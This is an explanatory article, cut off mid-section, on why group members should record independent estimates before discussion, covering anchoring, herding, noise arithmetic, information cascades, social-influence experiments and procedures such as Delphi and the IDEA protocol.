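# Independent judgments before discussion: how groups can avoid herding and anchoring

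## What the rule says and the arithmetic behind it

Independent judgment before discussion is a rule for groups that have to estimate something or decide between options. Each member privately records an answer before hearing anyone else's, and the group then combines the answers. The rule became widely known through two popular books, Annie Duke's *How to Decide* (2020) and *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. An older version of the practice, the Delphi method, dates from the 1950s and collects anonymous estimates in rounds.

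In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview with Sperling-Magro and Fusaro, Sibony describes three people who have to forecast next year's inflation. If each writes down a figure, the figures will be very different. But if Julia, the boss, speaks first and explains her figure, the other two gradually converge on it. If she says 4%, a colleague who came into the room thinking 2% now says 3%, or says nothing.

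The colleague may have been anchoring or herding. In anchoring, a number people have already seen or heard pulls their later estimates towards it, so after hearing 4%, the colleague may start to think 2% is low. Herding means moving towards what others have said instead of reporting one's own evidence. A colleague who herds may still believe 2% without saying so, perhaps because Julia decides on promotions. In an interview for strategy+business' *Stop trusting your gut* (2021), Duke compared a forming consensus to a snowball that turns into an avalanche. Junior people do not want to contradict the boss, and senior people who hear everyone else agree begin to doubt their own beliefs.

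An independent judgment is an estimate that a person forms and records before learning what the other members think. If all three people had written their figures down before Julia spoke, the 2% estimate would have been shared unchanged. Discussion can't alter a figure already on paper, and writing one down also forces people to be exact. Duke cites a survey by Michael and Andrew Mauboussin in which readers took "serious possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%, so people can agree on a phrase while having very different probabilities in mind.

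### What the two books prescribe

Sibony recommends having three people judge separately and averaging their judgments, or using some variation on that, instead of leaving the judgment to one person or having the three talk it over around a table. Kahneman described the broader principle in an interview with Frueh, *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*: "The real deep principle of what we call decision hygiene is independence." His example was witnesses who have not talked to each other and who, preferably, saw the event from different places.

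The three authors use "decision hygiene" to mean procedures that prevent errors of judgment without identifying which errors would have occurred. Kahneman told Greenberg (2021), in *Beyond cognitive biases*, that the term refers to handwashing, which kills germs without revealing which ones, whereas a vaccine or drug works against a particular disease. Sibony added that this makes the work thankless, because nobody is congratulated for not catching the flu.

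Averaging separate judgments is one of these procedures. Others include ranking cases against each other instead of scoring them on an absolute scale, and picking better judges. One person can also keep their own judgments independent of each other. An interviewer who scores a candidate's reliability, punctuality and originality one at a time, and only then forms an overall view, keeps the first impression from influencing everything else. Kahneman called this kind of structuring the most important recommendation. He also told Frueh that a fair amount of decision hygiene was speculative, with indirect support but no direct tests.

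Duke uses the same phrase, "decision hygiene", more narrowly. In her chapter on it, according to the summary in Admired Leadership's *How to Decide* (2021), she tells readers who want another person's real opinion to withhold their own and "stop infecting them". Duke told the venture capital firm a16z that people who want advice almost always begin by saying what they themselves believe, and after that they cannot tell whether the adviser agrees or is just being agreeable.

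Even if the leader of a group keeps quiet, the first member to speak sways the rest just as effectively as the leader would. So Duke asks for opinions before the meeting. Everyone gets the same information, scores each relevant point from zero to five, and emails the scores with a few sentences of explanation, without seeing anyone else's reply. The leader sorts the replies into points of agreement and points of difference, and members read the result before they meet. Duke would leave the names off at first, so that readers weigh each idea without knowing the rank of the person who holds it.

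The group then briefly covers what everyone agrees on and spends most of the meeting on the differences. Members with opposing scores explain their reasons, and the others ask about anything they haven't understood. Duke thinks a group can decide without agreeing, as long as its members have informed each other first.

Jeff Jordan, the a16z partner who interviewed Duke, had arrived at much the same practice when he was chief executive of the restaurant-booking company OpenTable. One or two people used to dominate every strategy discussion. Jordan began asking each manager to send in a list of priorities beforehand, or to divide an imaginary million dollars among twelve proposals, and then showed the group where the answers differed.

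Duke's book used "decision hygiene" in print some months before Kahneman's did, but that does not settle who thought of it first. Kahneman told Greenberg that "we coined the term", and the two sets of authors were in contact. Duke used Kahneman's expression "mediating judgments" in the a16z interview, and Nussbaum, in *Practical Tools for Better Decisions*, mentions a paper that Duke had recently written with Sunstein. Either side could have picked up the phrase from the other.

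Sibony averages the private answers, while Duke uses them mainly to find out where people disagree and leaves the rest to discussion. The arithmetic that follows directly supports averaging. It applies less to discussion, which can bring in facts that no average of the first answers contains.

### Bias, noise and what averaging removes

Sibony illustrates the two kinds of error with a kitchen renovation. Everyone underestimates how long it will take, and everyone gives a different figure. Bias is the average error of a set of judgments, here the shared optimism, while noise is unwanted scatter among judgments of the same thing. "Bias" in this sense is a statistic rather than a quirk of the mind, and one can occur without the other. If some judges are harsh and others lenient, each has a personal bias, but the differences between them are noise across the court.

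To put numbers on this, subtract the true value from each estimate. The average of the resulting errors is the bias, and their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the noise. The average of the squared errors is the mean squared error, and Kahneman gave Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the equation that connects all three:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

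The equation holds because each error is the average error plus a remainder, and the remainders add up to zero, so the cross-terms cancel when you average the squared errors. Kahneman called the equation trivial and extremely important. A unit of noise does as much damage as a unit of bias, at least where large errors are disproportionately harmful and overshooting is as harmful as undershooting.

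Suppose the kitchen will take 100 days, and people's guesses average 70 with a standard deviation of 40. The bias is −30, and the mean squared error of a single guess is 900 + 1,600 = 2,500. When we average 100 independent guesses, errors in opposite directions cancel. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so it falls from 40 to 4, and the mean squared error falls to 900 + 16 = 916. The bias stays at −30 because people still guess too low on average. With 10,000 guesses, the mean squared error would still be 900.16.

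This is why Kahneman could say that averaging improves accuracy even when nobody knows the bias. People can also measure noise without knowing the right answer, as he illustrated with a shooting target seen from behind. An observer cannot see the bullseye or tell whether the shots are off centre, but can see how widely the holes are spread. A group can likewise measure its own noise before the outcome is known, provided that its members committed to their judgments separately.

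Organisations that collect independent judgments tend to find more disagreement than they expected. At an insurance company Kahneman advised, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%, but the actual difference was 52%. Analysts at an investment firm who valued the same company from identical accounts differed by 44% on average. Kahneman argued that an ordinary case conference would have hidden most of this disagreement, because one person prepares the case and the others converge on that person's view.

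The standard example of a crowd with little bias is a competition to guess the weight of an ox once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton (1907) analysed 787 of the entries in *Vox Populi*. The middle estimate was 1,207 lb and the true weight was 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%. Retellings often give the mean, which was closer at 1,197 lb, but Galton reported it only when asked and never argued for it, as Overcoming Bias' *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* points out.

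The contest nearly followed the rule by accident. Galton recalled in a memoir that each entrant wrote an estimate on a ticket with a name and address, and that the best guesses won prizes, so people had a reason to write what they thought. But the contest tested only one question, and the crowd happened to have almost no bias on it.

### When errors go together

The square-root rule assumes that one member's error gives no clue to another's. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far that fails: it is the degree to which members of a group err in the same direction on the same question. At ρ = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 everyone makes the same mistake. If each of n members has an error with standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation ρ, then

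variance of the mean = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The formula comes from adding the n members' variances, each σ², to the n(n − 1) terms for pairs of members, each ρσ², and dividing the total by n². There are n − 1 times as many pair terms as variances, so the pair terms dominate in a large group.

In a group of ten whose individual errors have a standard deviation of σ = 20, the variance of the mean is 40 if the errors are unrelated, and its square root, the standard error, is 6.3. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the variance is 220 and the standard error is 14.8. Recruiting more people then barely helps, because as n grows the standard error falls only towards σ√ρ, here 14.1.

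| Group size | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 14.2 |
| No limit | 0 | 6.3 | 14.1 |

Ten people whose errors correlate at 0.5 are less accurate as a group than two people whose errors are independent. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a crowd of any size is no more accurate than ten people with independent errors.

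Correlated groups also look more accurate than they are. At ρ = 0.5, the variance of the members' answers around their own mean is about 200, compared with 400 for independent answers. An observer who assumed the ten answers were independent would estimate the standard error at about 4.5, less than a third of its real value. Kahneman described the same effect in discussions, where the second speaker moves towards the first, the group produces a "semblance of agreement", and the initial noise stays hidden. Who speaks first is a matter of chance, so the same members with a different opening speaker might have agreed just as firmly on something else.

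Conversation is only one source of ρ. People who have read the same reports, trained in the same place or think in the same way will make similar errors even without talking to each other, and the rule doesn't prevent this. Kahneman's best-known example is from his own experience, which he described to Duke in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*. He was on a team writing a school textbook on decision-making, and he asked everyone to write down how long the book would take. All the answers were between a year and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked a team member, the chairman of the education department, how similar groups had fared. The chairman said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years.

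The team had followed the rule by writing down their estimates privately before any discussion, but the estimates were close together and badly wrong. Even the chairman, who knew the record of comparable projects, had written something like two years. Kahneman attributed the error to people anchoring on their own plan and adjusting too little. Hiding members' estimates from one another doesn't prevent this, because each member already has the anchor. The correction came from a question asked aloud after the written estimates were in.

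### The diversity prediction theorem

The error equation has a second form, which often serves as an argument for mixed groups. For any set of estimates and their mean,

collective squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

where the collective error is the error of the mean, and diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from that mean. Let the truth be 100 and the estimates 70, 90 and 130. The squared errors are 900, 100 and 900, with an average of 633.3. The mean estimate is 96.7, and the squared distances from it average 622.2. The difference is 11.1, which is the squared error of 96.7.

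This is the equation for mean squared error rearranged, with bias² as the collective error and noise² as the diversity. Because diversity cannot be negative, the squared error of a group's mean is never larger than the average squared error of its members. It can easily be larger than the best member's, though. If the three had said 70, 90 and 100, their mean would have been 86.7, while the third would have been exactly right.

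Greater diversity does not by itself reduce the collective error, because spreading the estimates out usually also raises the average individual error. If each estimate in the example were twice as far from the mean, the three people would say 43.3, 83.3 and 163.3. Diversity would rise from 622.2 to 2,488.9, but the average individual error would rise to 2,500, so the collective error would still be 11.1.

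A group benefits from a member whose error offsets the error of the rest. Suppose a fourth person joins the original three and says 110. Diversity falls to 500, and the mean becomes exactly 100, the correct value. If the fourth person says 70, the mean drops to 90 and the collective squared error rises to 100, even though diversity is higher than in the first case, at 600.

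## How hearing others first changes a group's estimate

Once Julia's colleagues have heard her say 4%, their errors are no longer independent of hers, and by the correlation formula the group's average becomes less reliable. How much less depends on whether people anchor, in which case they still report part of what they privately thought, or herd, in which case they may report none of it.

### Anchoring when people speak in turn

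Take five people who estimate the same quantity one after another. Their private estimates have independent errors with variance σ². The first speaker states a private estimate unchanged. Each later speaker states the midpoint between a private estimate and the average of the figures stated so far. If xₖ is the k-th speaker's private estimate and Aₖ is the average after k speakers, then

Aₖ = (1 − 1/(2k)) Aₖ₋₁ + xₖ/(2k)

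If five people speak in turn, and each one after the first gives a figure halfway between their own estimate and the average of the earlier figures, the first speaker has the most influence on the group's average. The k-th figure makes up 1/k of the average, and half of that figure is the speaker's own estimate. The first speaker's share therefore starts at 100%, and the next four speakers multiply it by 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 9/10, which leaves 49%. If all five had written their estimates down first, the share would be 20%. When the individual estimates are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of the average is σ² times the sum of the squared shares. This is 0.20σ² if the five write their estimates down first and 0.31σ² if they speak in turn. Three people who write their estimates down have a variance of 0.33σ², so five people speaking in turn are barely more accurate.

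Real people may move less than halfway. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, showed people the average of several others' estimates and let them revise their own. In most cases the new answer lay between the person's first estimate and the average they saw, and these people moved a mean of 37% of the way toward it. At that rate, the first of five speakers still has twice as much weight in the group's estimate as a member would if everyone answered independently.

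| Share of the group average | Written privately | Moving 50% of the way | Moving 37% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speaker | 20% | 49% | 40% |
| Second | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| Third | 20% | 13% | 15% |
| Fourth | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| Fifth | 20% | 10% | 13% |
| Variance of the average | 0.20σ² | 0.31σ² | 0.25σ² |

Suppose Julia speaks first and says 4%, while her four colleagues each privately think 2%. If each colleague states the midpoint between their private estimate and the average of the estimates already given, they say 3%, 2.75%, 2.63% and 2.55% in turn. The group's average is then 2.98%, compared with 2.4% for the private estimates.

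In this model, speaking in turn adds noise but no bias. The shares always add up to 100%, so any error common to everyone stays the same size in the group's estimate. Speaking in turn also hides the extra noise by bringing the stated figures closer together. Their typical standard deviation is 0.46σ, about half the 0.89σ of five private estimates.

### Herding and information cascades

In the midpoint example, each speaker's private estimate still affects the figure they state, but when people choose between two options, their choices can fail to reflect their private evidence at all. Economists have modelled this since 1992, when Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published papers on it.

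Suppose one of two options, A or B, is correct, and each person gets a private signal that is right two times in three. People choose in order and see all earlier choices, though not the signals behind them. The first person follows their own signal. If the second person's signal agrees, both choose the same option, say A. The third person can infer two signals for A. Each multiplies the odds by two, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A, and a private signal for B only reduces them to 2 to 1. The third person therefore chooses A whatever their own signal was. That choice gives later people no new evidence, so each of them is in the same position as the third person and also chooses A, in what is called an information cascade.

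The first two signals are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. If they are split, the two choices cancel and the next two people start afresh, provided that people with evenly balanced evidence follow their own signal. Right cascades are four times as likely as wrong ones, so a cascade settles on the right answer 80% of the time. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has started is below 2%, and adding more people barely helps. If people with balanced evidence toss a coin instead, a cascade settles on the right answer only 71% of the time.

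When nine people vote privately on the same signals, the majority is correct 85.5% of the time. With 21 people the figure is 94.4%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. The cascade happens without fear of the boss or poor reasoning. The third person is right to copy, since copying raises their chance of being correct from 67% to 80%, but each time someone copies, the group loses that person's signal.

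Frey and van de Rijt tested sequential choice in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020). Groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions on computers. Each question had two options, such as which of two shapes was larger or which of two paintings was a van Gogh. In one condition people could see how many earlier participants had picked each option, and in the other they couldn't.

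The main analysis covers the 25 questions that most people got right on their own, which gives 200 majority decisions per condition over eight sessions. The majority was correct in 179 decisions when people answered independently and in 160 when they saw earlier choices. Independent answers did better in seven sessions and tied in the other. Yet people who saw earlier choices were individually more accurate, as the cascade model predicts.

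Hearing others first can make individuals more accurate while making majorities less accurate. Yang and Grenier explain how in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, using three groups of three. Working alone, two people in each group are right, so six of nine individuals and all three majorities are correct. Under influence, two of the groups become unanimous and right, which adds two correct individuals but no correct majorities, because those groups already had one. In the third group, the person who is wrong happens to speak first and wins over one other. Seven of nine individuals are now correct, but only two of the three majorities are.

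Frey and van de Rijt also ran the experiment online in groups of up to 100. Later participants eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on hard questions a wrong majority showed no tendency to correct itself, even after 100 people. In a 2020 European University Institute article, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, van de Rijt compared participants to the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, who copy the wrong judgments of those before them.

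Influence can also help a group. On questions that most people answer wrongly, the majority of a large independent group will almost certainly be wrong, but when people answer in sequence, a few correct early answers may sway the rest. In the groups of 100, majorities on such questions were correct 9% of the time without influence and 30% with it. The smaller online groups showed no such gain, and the experiments contained few questions of this kind, so the evidence that influence helps is weaker than the evidence that it harms.

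### Lorenz and colleagues' experiment on numbers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) ran the best-known experiment on numerical estimates, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They divided 144 students at ETH Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. Each student sat in a closed cubicle and could not talk to the others. The students answered six factual questions whose exact answers few people would know: the population density of Switzerland, the length of its border with Italy, the number of new inhabitants in Zurich in 2006, and the numbers of murders, rapes and assaults recorded in Switzerland that year.

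Students answered each of six questions five times. Between rounds, they learned nothing about the others' answers for two of the questions, saw the arithmetic mean of all twelve answers from the previous round for another two, and saw every answer from every earlier round for the remaining two. The researchers varied which questions fell under which condition. They paid 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10% of the truth, and smaller sums for estimates within 20% and 40%. Students gained nothing by agreeing with or misleading each other, so any who moved towards the others' answers presumably did so because they thought it would make them more accurate.

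The arithmetic mean of the first estimates did badly, with or without influence. It was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21.3% of cases. Most people guessed too low, while a few guessed far too high and pulled the mean up. The mean estimate for assaults was 135,051, and the true number was 9,272. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and converts the result back, was 6,039. On the logarithmic scale, the average was closer to the truth than individual estimates in 77.1% of cases. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured both error and diversity on that scale, so their conclusions about the crowd apply to its geometric mean.

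One of the three effects the study reported, the "social influence effect", is that the estimates converged without a significant improvement in the group's accuracy. In the control condition, where students answered again on their own, the estimates hardly converged.

The range reduction effect makes the spread of answers less informative to an outsider. When twelve estimates are sorted, the group scores 6 if the truth lies between the sixth and seventh, and 0 if it lies outside all twelve. Influence lowered the score by about one point, so an outsider had to include one more estimate on each side to capture the truth. This may be worse than a small error in the average for a decision-maker who treats the range of expert opinion as a guide to what is possible.

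Students rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after the first and fifth estimates. Those who had seen other answers gained more confidence than those who had not, because they took the convergence of estimates as a sign that they were getting closer to the truth. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013), high confidence was a good sign of an accurate answer before people saw each other's estimates, but a much less reliable one afterwards.

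The collective error in the experiment fell slightly under influence, especially when students saw the mean, though summaries often leave this out. Lorenz and colleagues attributed the drop to a quirk of their design. The students' geometric mean was usually a little below the truth, and the arithmetic mean they saw on the screen was far above it, so the feedback happened to move estimates in the right direction. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, reproduced this in a simulation. Showing the arithmetic mean always raised the geometric mean, which helped groups that started too low and harmed groups that started too high. The researchers therefore concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether influence is good or bad in general.

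Even the first estimates, made before anyone had seen other people's answers, seemed less diverse in the conditions with feedback. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people who know others will see their estimates feel uneasy about being far from the rest and guess more cautiously. The difference came mainly from the crime questions, so it may not be general. If this explanation is right, expecting to share an estimate can influence it, even when it is shared anonymously.

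The paper's title also overstates its results. The students' estimates became less diverse and the students gained false confidence, but the experiment doesn't show that influence made their average worse. By the diversity theorem, if diversity falls while collective error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen. In a dissertation with the same title as the 2017 paper, Becker (2018) notes that a reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this, and argues that the experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement in the group's accuracy.

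### When seeing numbers helped

Becker and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people online. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. Everyone first answered independently, then revised their answer twice. In the 13 decentralised groups of 40, each person was connected to four others and saw their average answer. In the 13 centralised groups, one randomly chosen person was connected to all the rest, who saw only that person's answer. Another eight groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

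In the decentralised groups, the spread of answers shrank by 43%, much as it had in Zurich. But the error of the mean also fell, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, with decreases in 12 of the 13 groups. In the control groups the error barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68, so the improvement did not come from simply thinking again.

The mean improved because accurate people moved less. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards their common average, the mean would have stayed where it was. Suppose the truth is 100, and one person says 100 and another says 160. If the first keeps their estimate and the second moves halfway towards it, the mean drops from 130 to 115. Becker and colleagues found that people with larger errors revised more, even after allowing for how far they were from the figure they saw. The group's mean improved more where this tendency was stronger.

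The centralised groups showed no reliable gain or loss overall, because the result depended on the first answer of the person in the middle. When that answer was on the same side of the group mean as the truth, the error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 standard deviations. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. A group couldn't have used earlier answers to choose a reliable person for the middle, since accuracy on one type of question hardly predicted accuracy on another. A meeting in which Julia speaks first resembles the centralised groups.

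Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, treats centralisation as the network property that governs the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) disagree that equal influence is always better. Their paper, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (first circulated as *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*), reanalyses data from 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks in four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker.

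In their model the group's final answer gives one randomly chosen person an extra weight ω, and the average of all n first estimates the remaining weight:

final answer = ω × central person's estimate + (1 − ω) × average of all estimates

At ω = 0 everyone's first estimate counts equally, and at ω = 1 one central person's estimate decides the answer. Whether a positive ω helps depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Suppose the truth is 110 and five people say 90, 100, 110, 120 and 1,000. Their mean is 284. If ω is one third and the central person said 100, the group's answer becomes 223, which is still poor but closer to the truth. The answer would also improve if the central person were any of the others except the one who said 1,000.

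The data fitted this account. Groups with equal influence had smaller errors when a bell curve described the first estimates better, and centralised groups had smaller errors when a distribution with a long tail of high values did.

However, the benefit comes largely from correcting a problem caused by using the arithmetic mean. In the example, the median of the private answers is exactly 110 without any influence. Centralisation also carries a risk that doesn't show up in a count of improvements. If the person who said 1,000 is in the middle, the answer becomes 523. The average error over all five possible central people is 174, the same as with no influence. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can change with the measure of error.

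### What decides whether influence helps

Influence helps when the numbers people see contain information they lack. *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (2017) tested the effect of mixing different proportions of informed answers into the numbers shown to participants. The group's median estimate became more accurate after people saw the numbers, except when no informed answers were included.

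People must also give those numbers the right weight. The decentralised groups improved because accurate people held firm, but on some questions the people who hold firm are wrong. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* calls a question tricky, rather than just difficult, if people tend to answer it confidently but wrongly. A question's trickiness strongly affected how accurate groups became after members saw others' answers.

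How a group displays other people's estimates also affects how much its members rely on them. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, gave 216 people either several other estimates or the geometric mean of those estimates. People followed the mean more than the separate estimates, and more still when it was based on more estimates. They also moved further towards numbers above their own than towards numbers below. For quantities that people usually underestimate, this asymmetry moves the group's estimate in the right direction. In *Crowd control* (2020), researchers used the asymmetry by sharing deliberately biased selections of estimates, which improved collective accuracy more than random selections did. A group could use this method only if it already knew whether its members tended to guess too high or too low.

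When a group chooses between two options, what matters most is whether people answer in sequence or all at once. Yang and Grenier model each person's choice as a mixture of private judgment and a tendency to follow the majority. On questions that most people would get right alone, moderate influence makes the majority less accurate if people answer in sequence, but more accurate if everyone answers at once and then revises. One mistaken first speaker can mislead the people who answer later, whereas a group that answers at once is misled only if a large share of its members start out wrong. On questions that most people would get wrong alone, both effects reverse.

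Answering simultaneously doesn't protect a nearly evenly divided group from herding once members see each other's answers. In one trial reported in *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021), the share of participants with the wrong answer rose from 53% to 74% after they saw each other's choices. In a small committee, changing one initial vote might have led to an equally large majority for the other answer.

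A group usually can't tell in advance whether a question is tricky, or whether its best-informed members will hold firm. Yang and Grenier therefore recommend that people write down their answers before sharing them. In Becker's experiments, where seeing others' numbers helped, all participants first recorded an independent estimate. Members who do this can still look at each other's numbers and revise, and the group can compare the two sets of answers, which it couldn't do if everyone had started by listening to Julia.

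## Turning private estimates into a group answer

Averaging everyone's private estimates would remove much of the noise, but it would also lose most of what only one member knows. Suppose four of five forecasters say inflation will be 2%, and the fifth says 5% because she knows that a cap on energy prices ends next month. The mean is 2.6% and the median is 2%. If the other four had known the cap was ending, all five might have said something close to 5%.

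Averaging can't correct for someone misreading the question. If one person forecasts average inflation over the year and another forecasts the rate in December, the mean of their figures is not a forecast of either. They would quickly find the mistake if they talked.

Averaging probabilities can give the wrong answer even when everyone reasons well. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and each of five people has an independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each person estimates 67%, so the average is also 67%. But together the five pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 32, which gives 97%. If all five people had relied on the same piece of evidence, 67% would be right. The estimates are identical in both cases, so members have to explain what evidence they used.

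Discussion spreads mistakes as well as facts. Norman Dalkey, who helped invent the Delphi method, pointed out that a group has at least as much misinformation as any one of its members. The procedures below all start with private estimates and differ mainly in how people communicate afterwards.

### Delphi

Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed Delphi in the early 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output to a certain level. Their estimates converged, but nobody knew the right answer, so the trial couldn't show whether the estimates had become more accurate.

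The procedure in Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) uses four questionnaires. Each expert first sends an estimate to an organiser, who sends everyone the median and the range containing the middle half of the estimates. The experts then revise their estimates, and anyone who stays outside that range gives reasons. In the later rounds, the organiser circulates an anonymous summary of the reasons, and the experts can respond to them and revise again. The group's answer is usually the median of the last round.

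*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains that anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals, while the organiser's summaries keep out irrelevant talk. Because the group's answer is a statistic calculated from their estimates, members have less reason to give in to pressure and can still disagree at the end.

Dalkey tested the method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, with questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. When the group's median changed between the first and second rounds, it became more accurate 64% of the time and less accurate 36% of the time. People who kept their first estimate tended to have started closer to the truth than people who changed it. Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern half a century later.

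However, the students moved much more strongly towards the median than towards the truth, so a given amount of agreement went with a larger error in the second round than in the first. Groups that received written reasons improved no more than groups that received only numbers, and in another experiment the answers were best in the second round and then got worse. These results cast doubt on Delphi as a way to share facts that only one member knows, although students guessing at almanac questions may have had few such facts to share.

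Dalkey also compared Delphi with ordinary discussion. Ten graduate students worked in two groups of five, which took turns using each method on 20 questions. Delphi was more accurate on 13 and discussion on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, found that Delphi outperformed a simple combination of separate estimates in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi did better in five studies, worse in one and the same in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. These counts ignore the size of the differences, and Rowe and Wright warned that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs in important ways from the original method.

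Results from students may not hold for experts forecasting in their own field. In a 1975 experiment by Klaus Brockhoff, bankers using Delphi tended to make smaller errors on almanac questions than bankers who met face to face, but larger errors on economic forecasts. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman had called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Rowe and Wright's count suggests that verdict was too harsh, but the evidence for Delphi is much stronger on almanac questions than on the long-range forecasts people often use it to make.

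### Procedures that let people talk

In estimate-talk-estimate, members write private estimates, discuss them openly, and then write new private estimates. The group combines the new estimates into its answer. Some writers use the name for Delphi itself, but here it means a procedure with a real conversation between the two rounds of estimates. Everyone knows who made which argument, but nobody has to announce a final number in front of the boss. The nominal group technique is similar. Members work silently, read out their answers in turn, discuss them, and then judge again in private.

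The usual evidence for talking is a 1973 experiment by David Gustafson and colleagues. People estimated how likely someone of a given height or weight was to be a man or a woman. According to Boje and Murnighan's summary in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques in Groups* (1978), groups that talked between estimates were more accurate than groups that exchanged written feedback. After written feedback, second estimates were no better than the first and sometimes worse.

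Boje and Murnighan's experiment gave the opposite result. They had 324 students answer four questions, two of them adapted from Gustafson's, in groups of three, seven or eleven. Each student made three estimates. Between estimates, some groups talked, others exchanged written estimates and reasons, and a third set of students reconsidered alone. The groups that talked had significantly larger errors than either of the others, yet their members rated their procedure most favourably. Boje and Murnighan used the arithmetic mean as the group's answer, so a few wild guesses may have influenced the result. The two experiments do not settle whether groups should talk or exchange written feedback.

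The IDEA protocol combines features of both methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses it and describes it as a modified Delphi. IDEA stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Experts first research the question alone and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator then shows everyone's figures under code names, and the experts discuss what the question means, what evidence they have and why they differ. They don't try to reach consensus. Each expert then privately makes a second estimate, and the facilitator combines these second estimates.

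*Noise* builds estimate-talk-estimate into a longer procedure for big decisions, the mediating assessments protocol. For example, a board deciding whether to buy another company first lists what it needs to assess, such as the target's finances, its technology and how well the two workforces would fit together. Analysts assess each item separately, as in Kahneman's interview example, and where possible rank it against comparable deals.

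At the meeting, the directors take one assessment at a time. Each privately rates it, perhaps on a phone, and the chair shows the spread of ratings without names. The directors discuss the differences and rate it again. Only after they have gone through the whole list do they discuss whether to buy. They can then use their intuition, which the protocol has them hold back until this point, along with the ratings. They don't use a formula to decide. Most of the evidence for the protocol comes from research on its parts, such as studies of structured job interviews, rather than from trials of the whole protocol.

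| Procedure | What members learn between estimates | Names | What the group uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Median, middle half, often written reasons | Hidden throughout | Median of the last round |
| Estimate-talk-estimate | Whatever people say in discussion | Known in discussion, hidden on final estimates | Combined second estimates |
| IDEA protocol | Everyone's figures, then discussion | Code names on figures | Combined second estimates |
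| Mediating assessments protocol | Spread of ratings on one assessment, then discussion | Hidden on ratings | Second ratings, then a joint decision |

### First estimates or final ones?

*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) tested a quick version of estimate-talk-estimate. University of Pennsylvania students answered 16 estimation questions, such as the height of the tallest building, with 92 to 96 students in each of three conditions. In two conditions, groups of eight to ten saw one another's first estimates and confidence ratings, chatted online for 90 seconds, and then answered again privately. In the third, students answered twice without contact.

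After chatting, students were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who worked alone didn't improve significantly on any. For the tallest building, the median error fell from 2,093 to 948 feet in the groups paid for collective accuracy, and from 1,770 to 1,673 feet among students working alone.

Gürçay and colleagues concluded that discussion improves a group's combined estimate, but their main tests measured the errors of individuals. Individuals can become more accurate just by moving towards the middle of the group's estimates, even if the middle stays the same. The same problem affects their reanalysis of the Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which they said agreed with their own results. Some evidence suggests that the middle moved too, since the most accurate members changed their estimates less than the others on 75% of the questions, and the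 least accurate changed more on all of them.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) measured combined answers in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute per question. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone. The main comparison used the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people.

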